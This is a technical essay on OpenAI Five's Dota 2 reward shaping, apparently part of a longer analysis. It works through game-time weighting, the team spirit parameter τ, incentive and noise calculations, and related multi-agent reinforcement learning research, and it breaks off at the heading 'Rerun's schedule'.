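The difference is large by the end of a long game. In both versions, winning at the very start would have been worth 10 points to each hero. With everything scaled, that falls to 1 point at minute 45. With the exemption, the Win term stays at 5, and only the other 5 points, for damage to the ancient, shrink. (This assumes that the exemption covered the Win term alone.)

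| Game time | Victory, all rewards scaled | Victory, Win term exempt | Tier 1 towers equal to an exempt victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10 minutes | 6.00 | 8.00 | 5.9 |
| 20 minutes | 3.60 | 6.80 | 8.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.16 | 6.08 | 12.5 |
| 45 minutes | 1.00 | 5.50 | 24.4 |

If the factor shrank every reward equally, a victory would always be worth 4.4 tier 1 towers. Because victory is exempt, it is worth more than 24 towers by minute 45. The other rewards had the most influence early in the game, when the result was far away, and victory gained weight relative to them as the end approached.

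The exemption also determines when winning becomes worth more than destroying the barracks in a lane, which gives each hero 12 points before weighting. The two are equal when the factor is 5/7, at about six and a half minutes. Barracks rarely fall anywhere near that early, so winning was worth more by the time a team could destroy them.

Scaling everything would also have made the timing of the result matter more. The losing team's penalty is the same size as the winners' reward, so each loser would have lost 2.79 points for a defeat at minute 25 but only 1.00 for one at minute 45. A team that was sure to lose could have avoided almost two-thirds of the penalty by holding out another 20 minutes, even before discounting. With the exemption, the same delay reduces the penalty only from 6.39 points to 5.50.

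## Team spirit: the formula and the choices it favours

Neither the subtraction nor the game-time weighting affected how five teammates divided their reward among themselves. Team spirit did. It is a single number between 0 and 1, written τ, and Berner and colleagues use it to define a hero's final reward as

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

where ρ_i is the hero's own raw reward and ρ̄ is the average raw reward of all five heroes on its team. At τ = 0 each hero receives only what it earned. At τ = 1 all five receive the average, whoever earned it.

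### What a hero keeps and what it receives

The average includes the hero's own reward, so a hero keeps somewhat more than the formula suggests at first sight. Writing the average out gives

r_i = (1 − 0.8τ)ρ_i + 0.2τ × (sum of the four teammates' raw rewards)

The shares and thresholds that follow from this are plain arithmetic, which Berner and colleagues leave to the reader.

| τ | Share kept of own reward | Share received of each teammate's | Weight of own reward relative to a teammate's |
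|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | No weight on teammates |
| 0.3 | 76% | 6% | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Even at τ = 0.5, the middle of the scale, a point a hero earns itself counts six times as much toward its reward as a point a teammate earns.

Heroes share penalties in the same way as rewards. A hero killed from full health loses 3 points of raw reward. With full sharing, it loses only 0.6 points, and each of its teammates also loses 0.6.

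### When a sacrifice pays

Suppose a hero gives up c points of raw reward and a teammate gains b points as a result. The hero's own reward changes by

0.2τb − (1 − 0.8τ)c

which is positive only if

b/c > (5 − 4τ)/τ

Training makes the sacrifice more likely when the change is positive and less likely when it is negative. The right-hand side is the number in the last column of the table. For the change to be positive, the teammate must gain more than 12.7 times the hero's loss at τ = 0.3, more than 2.25 times the loss at τ = 0.8, and more than the loss itself at τ = 1. If several teammates benefit, b is their combined gain.

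A hero might give up 100 gold of farming (0.6 points) to guard a teammate, who can then safely collect an extra 300 gold (1.8 points). The team gains 1.2 points whatever the value of τ. The guard loses 0.35 points at τ = 0.3 and 0.18 at τ = 0.5, but gains 0.07 at τ = 0.8 and 0.24 at τ = 1. The guard breaks even at about τ = 0.71. Below that, training discourages the trade even though it raises the team's total shaped reward.

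Rescues need much less team spirit, because preventing a kill also avoids a loss from the zero-sum subtraction. Suppose a hero loses half its health (0.56 points) to save a level 10 teammate that is also at half health and would otherwise die. The teammate avoids a loss of 2.44 points (1.44 for health and 1 for the death). If team spirit were the only incentive, the rescue would increase the rescuer's reward only above about τ = 0.60. But the kill would also have given an enemy 2.05 points, and the subtraction would have taken 0.41 points from every hero on the victim's team. Including that avoided loss, the rescue increases the rescuer's reward above about τ = 0.16.

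### Two heroes and one last hit

Two heroes near the same dying creep compete only for v, the net gain from landing the last hit. With the 2019 weights, v is about 0.14 points for a ranged creep.

A hero that lands the blow receives (1 − 0.8τ)v. If its teammate lands it instead, the hero receives 0.2τv. The difference is

(1 − 0.8τ)v − 0.2τv = (1 − τ)v

so the incentive to beat a teammate to the creep shrinks in a straight line as τ rises. For the ranged creep it is 0.14 points at τ = 0, about 0.10 at τ = 0.3, 0.03 at τ = 0.8 and nothing at τ = 1.

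The two heroes can also get in each other's way when they race for a creep, and waste it. This example assumes that a hero always gets the creep when its teammate stands back, and that when both try, they have equal chances but sometimes both miss. At τ = 0.3, joining the race is worthwhile for a hero unless the pair would miss more than 85% of the creeps they contest. At τ = 0.8, the limit is about 38%. At τ = 1, standing back is better if the pair would miss any.

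Even with full sharing (τ = 1), a support is indifferent to whether it or a core takes a creep, because the reward counted a unit of gold equally for every hero. The support has a reason to leave the creep only if the core would turn the gold into more reward later. If that later reward comes from Solo events such as kills, the usual threshold applies. At τ = 0.8, the creep has to be worth 2.25 times as much reward to the core as to the support, including later reward. If the later reward comes from towers, the support receives the full Team reward at any τ.

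### How sharing favored towers over farming

A tier 1 tower was worth 2.25 points to each hero at every τ, because averaging five equal rewards leaves each one unchanged. But a hero that earned a Solo reward kept less of it as τ rose. Raising team spirit therefore made towers more attractive compared with farming, without changing either weight.

| τ | Gold a hero must collect alone to match its reward for a tier 1 tower |
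|---|---|
| 0 | 375 |
| 0.3 | 493 |
| 0.5 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,042 |
| 1 | 1,875 |

Berner and colleagues remark that when team spirit is 1, the total reward is five times higher for Team rewards than for Solo ones. This is true of the team's summed reward at any τ, because sharing doesn't change the total. τ determines how much of the difference appears in the reward of the hero making the choice, from none of it at τ = 0 to all of it at τ = 1.

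This matters most when a hero can receive the reward for a tower without helping to destroy it. Suppose four heroes are attacking a tier 1 tower. The fifth can join them and raise the chance of success from 60% to 80%, or it can collect 100 gold elsewhere. If the whole tower reward depends on success, joining adds 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45 points to the fifth hero's expected reward. At τ = 0 the gold is worth 0.6 points to that hero, so it does better by farming, even though joining would bring the team 2.25 points in total and the gold only 0.6. At τ = 0.5 the gold is worth 0.36 points to the hero, so it does better by joining. Joining becomes the better choice above about τ = 0.31.

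Sharing also reduces a hero's penalty for dying to take an objective. If a level 10 hero can destroy a tier 1 tower only by dying from full health, the hero loses 1.16 points from the trade at τ = 0 and gains 1.24 at τ = 1. Both figures include the 0.41 subtracted for the enemy's kill.

If all five heroes farm together, however, team spirit does not change how farming compares with taking a tower. When each hero collects 375 gold, each earns 2.25 points and the average is also 2.25, so τ drops out of the formula and the result matches a tier 1 tower at every setting. Team spirit changes what one hero gains by acting differently from the others, but not the team's total reward for any joint plan. It could still shape the behavior of a single network playing all five heroes, because training evaluated each hero's actions using that hero's own reward.

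### What full sharing leaves out

Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately care about τ = 1, which they call "the actual reward signal of interest," because they want actions that serve the success of the entire team. At τ = 1 every hero has an incentive to raise the team's total, but that total is still the shaped reward, which counts gold, health and towers using weights the designers chose. Before game-time weighting, a victory is worth 50 points to the team, the same as collecting about 8,300 gold, whatever the value of τ.

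Parameters left over from an early experiment with team spirit show that the shaped reward and winning can diverge. For a short time, OpenAI picked τ at random for each training game from a list of four values and gave the network an input showing which value applied. The team hoped this would encourage a mixture of selfless and selfish games. It soon decided that the randomization wasn't helping and fixed the input at one entry, but the input's 128 learned parameters stayed in the network.

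A team member debugging a failed surgery later found that setting these parameters to zero made the agent better. The altered version won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward stayed roughly the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement by itself. They don't know why zero was a special value.

### A setting for training, not for a match

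In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that team spirit controlled teamwork. It did this only by changing the rewards used in training. The heroes had no communication channel, and τ passed no information between them. It could make helping a teammate worthwhile, but a hero still had to work out from its observations when the teammate needed help. τ had no direct effect in matches against humans, because the network was no longer learning.

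Some press coverage of the announcement presented a change during training as a change within each match. The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* described team spirit as a separate reward function that rose during each match, so that the bots began every game with individual goals and later turned to shared ones. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, also described the bots as selfish at first "in a match".

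OpenAI raised τ over the course of training, across a huge number of games, so a hero shared its reward on practically the same terms in the first minute of a game as in the last. Of the adjustments to the reward, only the game-time weighting changed with the time elapsed in a game. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* correctly called team spirit a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose and the network does not learn.

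### The same blend in game theory

Game theorists had used such blends of individual and group reward for years to model altruism. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) describes a 2008 model by Chen and Kempe in which a player acts on (1 − β) times its own cost plus β/n times the total cost to all n players. With rewards in place of costs and n = 5, this is the team spirit formula.

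Apt and Schäfer's own version adds to each player's payoff a fraction α of the social welfare, which is the sum of everyone's payoffs. Multiplying all of a hero's rewards by the same number doesn't change which choice is best for it, so the two scales convert directly:

α = τ / (5(1 − τ))

A team spirit of τ = 0.3 corresponds to α ≈ 0.09, τ = 0.5 to α = 0.2, and τ = 0.8 to α = 0.8. As τ approaches 1, α grows without limit.

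They use α to measure how much altruism a game requires. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible social welfare is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own action. (Strictly, it is the lower limit of such values.) For the Prisoner's Dilemma with n players, where cooperating costs a player c and benefits each of the others by b, the level is

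c / (b(n − 1) − c)

If a hero can give up 1 point to bring each of its four teammates 1 point, the ratio of its loss to the team's net gain is 1/3, so the hero breaks even at τ = 0.625. This matches the sacrifice threshold for a combined gain of 4 points.

The fifth hero's choice between a tower and 100 gold resembles the public goods game, another of Apt and Schäfer's examples. Each player can contribute to a common pot, which grows by a factor m before the n players split it equally, and a selfish player contributes nothing. The hero gives up 0.6 points to add 2.25 to the team, so m = 2.25/0.6 = 3.75. With n = 5, Apt and Schäfer's formula for the selfishness level, (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), gives about 0.09. This converts to τ ≈ 0.31, the value at which the hero switched from farming to joining the attack.

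Apt and Schäfer also point out that if a social optimum is an equilibrium at one value of α, it remains one at every higher value, so in their analysis more sharing never makes cooperation less stable. This gives OpenAI no reason to begin with a low τ, but the analysis treats the payoffs of actions as known. OpenAI Five's heroes had to discover them from experience, in games where nine other heroes were acting at the same time.

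### Difference rewards

Designers of learning teams also face this second problem. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to turn a "world utility", which rates the behavior of a whole system, into private rewards that separate learners can realistically optimize. The simplest answer is to give every learner the world utility, which is called a team game. Setting team spirit to τ = 1 creates a team game with the shaped reward, since each hero receives the team's average, which is the total divided by five. According to *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, the drawback is that an agent in a large system may struggle to tell how its own actions affect the result.

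A difference reward deals with this by subtracting what would have happened anyway:

D_i = G − G₋ᵢ

Here G is the team's total reward, and G₋ᵢ is the total the team would have received if hero i had taken some fixed default action. The hero's choice does not affect G₋ᵢ, so any action that raises D_i raises the team's total by the same amount.

Two events show how this differs from team spirit. In the first, a hero gains 1 point in a way that leaves a teammate 2 points worse off, when by default the hero would have left the point alone. In the second, a teammate on the far side of the map gets a kill worth 2.05 points without the hero's help.

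| Reward scheme | Hero's reward for taking the point | Hero's reward for the distant kill |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| τ = 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.21 |
| τ = 1 | −0.20 | +0.41 |
| Difference reward | −1.00 | 0 |

Without sharing, the hero gains reward from an action that hurts its team. Full sharing removes that incentive but also rewards the hero for a kill it had nothing to do with. Intermediate values of τ reduce one problem but worsen the other, whereas the difference reward avoids both in this example.

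*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes the advantage as better "learnability", a measure of how much an agent's reward depends on its own move rather than on the other agents' moves. A difference reward called the Wonderful Life Utility usually has far better learnability than a team game. But a group's rewards generally can't be both fully aligned with the common goal and free of all influence from other agents.

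G₋ᵢ is hard to compute. In Dota 2, OpenAI would have had to replay the game from the same moment with one hero's action changed, or use a trained model to estimate the outcome, for each of five heroes at some 20,000 decisions a game. Team spirit needs only the five raw rewards, which the system has already calculated. Berner and colleagues don't discuss difference rewards. Their value function removes some of the same noise, but only the part it can predict.

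## Why reward sharing began low

Under full sharing, a hero receives a fifth of the reward for every kill its teammates make, even on the far side of the map. OpenAI dealt with this by keeping team spirit low at first and raising it as training went on. Berner and colleagues explain the choice in a few sentences, which amount to this argument:

1. The goal is for the whole team to succeed, so full sharing (τ = 1) is the right reward in the end.
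2. Rewarding a hero for its teammates' actions makes it harder to tell which of its own actions were good.
3. Early in training, heroes mainly need to learn how to fight and act well individually.
4. Sharing should therefore start low, while heroes learn those skills, and rise later.

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding things like gold and kills, which should make credit assignment easier, may "backfire" when one hero receives the reward for what another did.

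### How much noise sharing adds

Suppose a hero lands the last hit on a ranged creep, for a net gain of 0.14 points, just as a distant teammate kills a level 10 opponent for 2.05. Without sharing, the hero receives only the 0.14 points for the creep. With full sharing, it receives 0.03 points for the last hit and 0.41 for the kill, and it would have received the same 0.41 if it had missed the creep. Such coincidences average out over many games, but training then needs more data.

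Berner and colleagues don't say how much more. A simple model, which is not theirs, gives a rough idea. Assume that the five heroes' raw rewards vary independently, each with variance σ². A hero's final reward contains 1 − 0.8τ of its own raw reward and τ/5 of each teammate's. The variance of the final reward then has two parts:

from the hero itself: (1 − 0.8τ)²σ²

from its four teammates: 4(τ/5)²σ²

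If an action adds one point to the hero's own raw reward, the hero receives 1 − 0.8τ of it. Sharing therefore shrinks the signal while adding noise. Compared with no sharing, the noise relative to the signal is

1 + 4(τ/5)² / (1 − 0.8τ)²

The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so training also needs this many times as much data to detect the action's effect equally reliably.

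The same model shows what low sharing costs. If an action helps only a teammate, the hero receives τ/5 of the benefit, and the amount of data needed is

((1 − 0.8τ)² + 4(τ/5)²) / (τ/5)²

Both columns below are multiples of the data a hero would need, without sharing, to detect an equal benefit to itself.

| τ | Data needed to learn what helps the hero itself | Data needed to learn what helps a teammate |
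|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No signal |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

Moderate sharing adds very little noise. Compared with τ = 0, a hero needs 11% more data at τ = 0.5 to learn what is good for itself, and five times as much at τ = 1. In this model, noise is a good reason not to start at full sharing, but it gives little reason to start at 0 rather than 0.3. Learning to help is very slow at low settings, and the data required falls steeply as τ rises.

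### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the enemy team. The zero-sum step subtracts the average of the five enemies' rewards from each hero's reward, which adds 0.2σ² of variance at every value of τ. As sharing increases, the hero's own signal shrinks while this noise stays constant. Including it changes the figures in the middle column to 1.2 at τ = 0, 1.37 at τ = 0.3 and 10 at τ = 1. At full sharing, all ten heroes contribute equally to the variance of the reward, so a hero's own rewards account for only a tenth of it.

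Some heroes' rewards also vary more than others'. While a support stands in its lane, its teammates may be killing and dying elsewhere. If each teammate's reward has ten times the variance of the hero's own, and the enemies are again left out, the factor is 1.25 at τ = 0.3 and 41 at τ = 1. Full sharing would make it especially hard to learn small, routine skills, such as last hitting while teammates fight elsewhere.

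The rewards also aren't independent, since several heroes often gain or lose together in a team fight. If the rewards of every pair of teammates have a correlation of 0.2, the factor at full sharing rises from 5 to 9. But some of that correlation is useful signal. If a hero stuns an opponent and a teammate gets the kill, the hero should learn from the teammate's reward, but without sharing it receives none of it.

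Low team spirit couldn't reduce the noise from Team rewards, which are the same at any τ, so it didn't help a hero learn how much it had contributed to destroying a building.

Along with the value function, a method called generalized advantage estimation helped reduce the total noise. It scores an action by the prediction errors that follow it, which are the differences between what the value function predicted and what happened. At OpenAI's setting, the weight of an error falls by about 5% with each decision, so it halves in 1.8 seconds and drops to a tenth in 6 seconds. A teammate's unexpected kill therefore affects the score of the hero's present action if it comes two seconds later, but has almost no effect if it comes a minute later. The weighting applies equally to errors caused by the hero and by its teammates, so it lowers the noise without changing the ratios in the table.

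### The experiment on early training

OpenAI tested team spirit in an ablation, a set of training runs that differ in one setting. It compared them by how quickly they reached a given TrueSkill rating:

speedup = (versions the baseline needed) / (versions the tested run needed)

Here, a version is an update of the network's parameters that OpenAI released to the machines playing the games. The baseline in OpenAI's small experiments had a team spirit of 0.3 and a horizon of 180 seconds. These experiments covered about a week of training and used batches of 122,880 time steps, an eighth of Rerun's batch size. The team spirit runs appear to have used the same setup.

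Below a rating of 125, the run without reward sharing did best. Runs with team spirit set to 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 gave the largest speedup at ratings of 150 and 175. The ratings come from winning games, so producing more shaped reward doesn't by itself raise a run's rating.

The result fits the argument for starting team spirit low, but the differences between settings may be less reliable than they look. Four runs of the baseline with identical settings varied by about 2 TrueSkill points, and OpenAI couldn't afford to repeat every experiment, so a narrow lead for one setting could be due to chance.

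The simple model explains part of the pattern. Raising τ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds little noise, but learning what helps a teammate then takes three-quarters less data, so 0.5 should pull ahead once heroes have skills worth combining. The early lead of τ = 0 is harder to explain, because the model predicts almost no difference between 0 and 0.3. Teammates' rewards may have varied much more than the hero's own, or the lead may have been luck. The ablation can't show that less noise was the reason, because it measured how well the agents played and not the noise in their training, and because changing τ also changed each hero's incentives.

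These results come from early in training. A rating of 175 was 79 points below that of the version that beat OG. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that τ = 1 would be best later in training, but the ablation stopped too soon to test this.

The ablation result is harder to apply to the main training run because OpenAI Five trained on batches 8 to 26 times as large as those in the small experiments. If the samples were independent, the larger batches would have reduced the noise variance of each update by the same factor. High team spirit would then have done less harm in the main run than in the ablation, and the best setting might have risen sooner.

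Another OpenAI experiment seems to contradict the claim that noise matters most at the start. Increasing the batch from 122,880 to 983,040 time steps let an agent reach a rating of 175 with about 2.5 times fewer versions. The benefit was smaller at a rating of 100 and seemed to grow with skill. Larger batches help mostly by averaging out noise, so noise seems to have become more of an obstacle as the agents improved. If so, fading noise was not a reason to raise τ, and the reason must be that selfish incentives did more harm as training went on. This is plausible, because guarding a teammate achieves little while the teammate can barely collect gold, and much more once the teammate can use the safety well.

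### How the difficulty grows with the number of agents

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning from a shared reward alone can require far more experience in a large group. In their example, each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one worth 1 point and the other 0. The learner sees only the group's average reward and must work out the right action for every agent.

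The proof counts how much the learner can find out. The average can take only n + 1 different values, so after m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m possible records of results. If that number is small compared with the 2^n possible combinations of right actions, the learner can't reliably tell them apart. To come close to the best policy in every such task, it needs at least

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

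trials, which grows almost in proportion to n. For 400 agents this is about 21 trials, and for 100,000 it is about 2,800. No random noise is involved, because the rewards in this example are deterministic. The average simply contains too little information about each agent.

For a team of five, the formula gives a minimum of 0.12 trials, which is too low to be a useful bound. Counting directly gives a better one. Five agents have 32 possible combinations of right actions, but one average has only six possible values, so a learner needs at least two trials to be sure of finding the right combination. If each agent saw its own reward, one trial would be enough. The theorem is therefore more relevant to large groups than to OpenAI's team of five, though the simple noise model also gives a penalty that grows in proportion to team size, with a factor of n for n heroes at full sharing.

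Bagnell and Ng also showed that with access to each agent's own reward, the number of trials can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. This requires strong assumptions. Each agent must directly influence only a limited number of neighbors, the learner must know who those neighbors are, and its exploration must visit every local situation often enough. In Dota 2, however, a hero can teleport across the map and affect any of the other nine.

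The method behind this result also differs from low team spirit in what it maximizes. The learner uses individual rewards to build a model of the task, then searches for the policy with the highest total reward for the group. A hero at τ = 0 learns from its individual reward too, but it is trained to maximize that reward rather than the total. Team spirit therefore controls both how clearly a hero's reward reflects the effects of its own actions and what the hero is trained to maximize.

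In one of Bagnell and Ng's demonstrations, which is closer to OpenAI's situation, agents maintain a ring of computers that fail at random, and a failed computer makes its neighbors more likely to fail. With a simple policy-learning algorithm, agents trained on local rewards needed about the same number of examples at every network size tested, up to more than 100 computers. With the global reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The agents trained on local rewards did well, although Bagnell and Ng point out that they weren't guaranteed to reach the best result for the whole network.

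Agents learn more slowly from a shared reward, but it can still lead them to the best outcome for the group. In a simulation by Wolpert and Tumer, agents that chose which nights to attend eventually reached that outcome when each received the global reward.

### Reducing noise without changing the goal

OpenAI could, in principle, have kept τ = 1 from the beginning and reduced the noise in some other way. The best-known method is COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward Q for a situation s and a particular set of actions by all the agents. It then judges agent i's action by comparing that estimate with an average over the other actions the agent might have taken:

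A_i = Q(s, a_i, a₋ᵢ) − Σ π_i(a′) Q(s, a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay fixed, and π_i(a′) is the probability that agent i would have chosen action a′.

Suppose the critic estimates that the team will earn 3 points if a hero joins an attack and 2 if it farms, and the hero currently does each half the time. The average is 2.5, so joining scores +0.5 and farming −0.5. As with a difference reward, a teammate's distant kill cancels out because it raises both estimates equally. OpenAI Five's value function couldn't cancel out a teammate's contribution this way, because it estimated future reward from the situation alone, without the actions teammates had just chosen as input.

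Subtracting this average doesn't change the direction in which training pushes the policy on average, because the subtracted value doesn't depend on the action the hero took. Low team spirit does change that direction, because it changes how much each hero's points count in the reward. At τ = 0.3, a hero's own points count almost 13 times as much as a teammate's, and more data would only make the hero better at pursuing that reward.

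However, COMA works only as well as its critic. In Dota 2, the critic would have had to produce reasonable estimates for 8,000 to 80,000 actions per hero, most of which the hero would rarely or never try.

Methods like COMA may not always be worth the trouble. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains teams of language models by giving every agent the same collective reward, without estimating individual contributions. It cites two studies from 2020 and 2022 in which PPO with shared parameters, trained on the team reward alone, matched methods like COMA on StarCraft benchmarks. It also cites a hide-and-seek experiment in which agents trained this way developed a division of labor. OpenAI Five also used PPO with shared parameters, so it might have learned with τ = 1 throughout, though more slowly.

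*COSAC* (2026) provides opposing evidence from an experiment on multiple-choice reasoning questions. It tested two rewards, each alone and then in an equal mixture. The first was the proportion of agents that answered correctly. The second was given only when the most common answer was correct, and was larger when more agents agreed on it. The COSAC method, which estimates each agent's contribution counterfactually, outperformed the other methods in all three cases, and its lead was largest under the second reward alone. This fits the idea that individual credit matters more when the reward depends on the group's joint result, though the test used only ten questions. Both rewards were for the whole team, so the weight between them did not play the role of τ.

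### Later tests of individual and team rewards

The closest later comparison to OpenAI's schedule is *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which trained a team to attack in one half of the pitch in the Google Research Football simulator. The algorithm controlled every attacking player except the goalkeeper, against scripted opponents. The team reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. Players could also receive individual rewards for good shots, passes and ball possession, and penalties for mistakes such as running offside.

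Wang and colleagues trained each method for 50 million steps with four random seeds. Every 500,000 steps, they measured the average number of goals over 50 games.

| Reward used in training | What happened to the number of goals |
|---|---|
| Individual only | Rose quickly, then fell after about 15 million steps |
| Team only | Rose slowly but finished joint highest |
| Individual plus team | Rose quickly but finished below team only |
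| Individual for 20 million steps, then team only | Followed individual only at first, then rose after the switch |
| Separate individual and team policies (Wang and colleagues' method) | Rose fastest and finished joint highest |

The first two rows support OpenAI's argument. Individual rewards taught useful skills quickly, but players later found ways to earn more of them while scoring fewer goals. Players took longer to learn from the team reward but got better results in the end. A fixed sum of the two also gave a quick start but kept some of the conflict between earning individual rewards and scoring goals, which is a reason to change the balance during training rather than look for one good compromise.

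Wang and colleagues' own method trains two policies for each player, one on individual rewards and one on the team reward. It first pulls the team policy toward the individual one to help it learn basic skills, then later pulls the individual policy toward the team one. The method reached an average of six goals within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Like OpenAI's approach, it gradually shifts influence from individual to team reward, but the team policy never has to optimize a mixture of the two.

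Switching from individual to team reward failed in some of the smaller tasks. In one, five predators chased two faster prey. A predator earned 5 points for touching a prey, but the team earned its 20 points only if more than one predator touched the same prey. Agents that trained on individual rewards for the first half of the run did as well as agents trained only on individual rewards until the switch, then gradually forgot what they had learned because the team reward was too rare to maintain those skills. In another task, three agents had to reach a target together while individual rewards discouraged them from colliding. Neither the team reward alone nor the switch produced a useful policy.

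OpenAI Five was less prone to this kind of forgetting. Raising τ to 1 replaced a hero's own shaped reward with the team's average shaped reward, which still changed with every last hit and loss of health. In the football and predator tasks, switching to the team reward also made rewards rarer, so those experiments don't isolate the effect of sharing. A direct test would compare fixed and rising values of τ with the same frequent rewards, and run long enough for the selfish settings to fall behind.

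Many later systems keep the balance fixed. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) calls training on a mixture of selfish and social rewards the simplest way to make agents consider both, as drivers must when they want to go fast without endangering others. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a method for training language models to work together, gives each agent its own local reward plus the team's reward multiplied by a constant α, which is the same for every task. In the simplest version, the team reward is 1 for solving the task, and the local reward depends only on whether the agent's output has a valid format.

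### Whether full sharing is the right target

A team can still do its best when its agents give some weight to their own interests. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must complete a shared task but have their own preferences about how to do it. Each agent acts on a linear mixture of the shared objective and its own preferences, much as heroes do at intermediate values of τ. The paper shows that such agents can reach an equilibrium with the highest possible reward for the shared task, even when their preferences don't fully match it.

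That result means a good outcome can be stable, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will find it. It also implies that τ = 1 may not have been strictly necessary for good teamwork in OpenAI Five, since τ = 0.8 already favored all but the larger sacrifices.

Another question is what heroes should share. *s³* (2026), another method for training groups of language models, rewards a team when at least one of its agents reaches the right answer, and deducts up to a quarter of that reward for the text the team generates. It avoids averaging over the agents because each would then earn reward for its own correct answer, which would encourage them to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus.

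At τ = 1, team spirit averages Solo rewards across the team. A team whose five heroes each collect 100 gold alone therefore earns the same immediate reward as a team in which four heroes protect a core while it collects 500 gold.

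## How team spirit was raised in the two long runs

OpenAI published four versions of its team spirit schedule, and no two are the same. The main reason is that they describe different agents.

| Where it appeared | Agent it describes | τ at the start | τ at the end | Weight of a hero's own reward relative to a teammate's at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post of June 2018 | June 2018 version | 0 | 1 | 1 |
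| The team's 2018 reward description | Probably the June 2018 version | 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| Berner and colleagues | OpenAI Five | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Berner and colleagues | Rerun | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.25 |

In its June post, OpenAI described the system as of 6 June 2018, before the run that became OpenAI Five. After the match on 5 August, OpenAI listed the 6 June model separately and wrote that the newer version's parameters had been training since 9 June. The log that Berner and colleagues published begins on 30 June. If OpenAI Five started from the parameters in training since 9 June, those parameters had already trained for three weeks, at an unknown team spirit, before the log's first entry.

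It is unclear which agent the 2018 reward description covers. It has no reward for taking the Aegis, which fits the June version, because that version played without Roshan. (OpenAI announced in July that it had lifted this restriction.) "0 to 1" may therefore be a rounded form of 0.2 to 0.97. The rounding would matter little at the top of the range, since a hero's own reward counts 1.15 times as much as a teammate's at 0.97 and the same at 1. At the bottom, a hero receives 4% of each teammate's reward instead of nothing, so training began with nearly selfish heroes either way. In the simple noise model used earlier, a hero at τ = 0.2 needs about 445 times as much data to learn what helps a teammate as it would need, without sharing, to learn what helps itself.

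Berner and colleagues don't say when they raised team spirit (τ) in OpenAI Five. The only clue is that they added an item called Divine Rapier on 28 November 2018, after τ had reached 1. OpenAI Five therefore trained with fully shared rewards for at least its last 145 days, about half of the ten months, including the whole period in which it prepared for OG. τ may or may not have reached 1 by August 2018, when OpenAI Five lost both games at The International.

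### Changing the setting by hand

The developers had no formula for when to raise τ, so they watched the agent's progress and changed training settings when it levelled off. They usually changed a setting at a constant rate over one to three days. They lacked the compute to try each change in a separate run first, so they experimented on OpenAI Five itself, keeping the changes that seemed to work and reversing others. Berner and colleagues do not claim that the resulting settings were the best.

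"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" explains the value of introducing new game features gradually. When OpenAI first gave the network control of buyback all at once, it used the action badly, and the heroes began adapting their whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. A sudden jump in team spirit could have caused a similar problem through the value function. At τ = 0.3, a hero that makes a kill worth 2.05 points keeps 1.56 of them. At τ = 0.8, it keeps 0.74. A value function trained at the lower setting would predict about twice the reward the hero now received for the kill, so PPO could make a good attack less likely until the estimates caught up. Spread evenly over two days, the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 is about 0.01 an hour.

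Adjusting τ during a single run leaves no control group. If progress resumed after τ went up, the extra sharing might have helped, but the agent might also have got past the plateau without it or benefited from another change made the same week. OpenAI Five went through more than twenty surgeries, and restarts and reversals stretched its 180 days of training over ten months.

The developers had trouble tracing the effects of other changes too. In a question-and-answer session that team member nadipity hosted on Reddit in April 2019, another developer said training had been unstable for several weeks before the match against OG. The runs got worse so slowly that the team couldn't be sure of the cause. They suspected newly added actions and parameters, so they reversed many of them at the last minute and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the network.

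In the last few days before The International, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to choose such settings, and the team came to call this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers". The paper doesn't report whether the team also changed team spirit during this search.

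### The attempt to train on several values at once

OpenAI briefly experimented with using a random τ in each game instead of raising it on a schedule. This would have let the network practise selfish and selfless styles of play during the same period of training, rather than moving from one to the other as τ rose.

The value function needed the current τ as an input because the same situation is worth different amounts at different values of τ. A hero about to make a kill can expect a large reward in a selfish game and a small one in a game with full sharing.

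Berner and colleagues don't report the four values or any measurements behind their decision that the randomization wasn't helping, so it's hard to tell whether a longer trial would have worked. One likely drawback is that the network played only about a quarter of its games at each setting, although the researchers ultimately cared about just one. A short trial is also unlikely to show whether early variety helps later.

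OpenAI then fixed the input at one entry, so the network received no information about the current value of τ when the developers later raised it. The network could adapt only by training on the new rewards.

### Rerun's schedule

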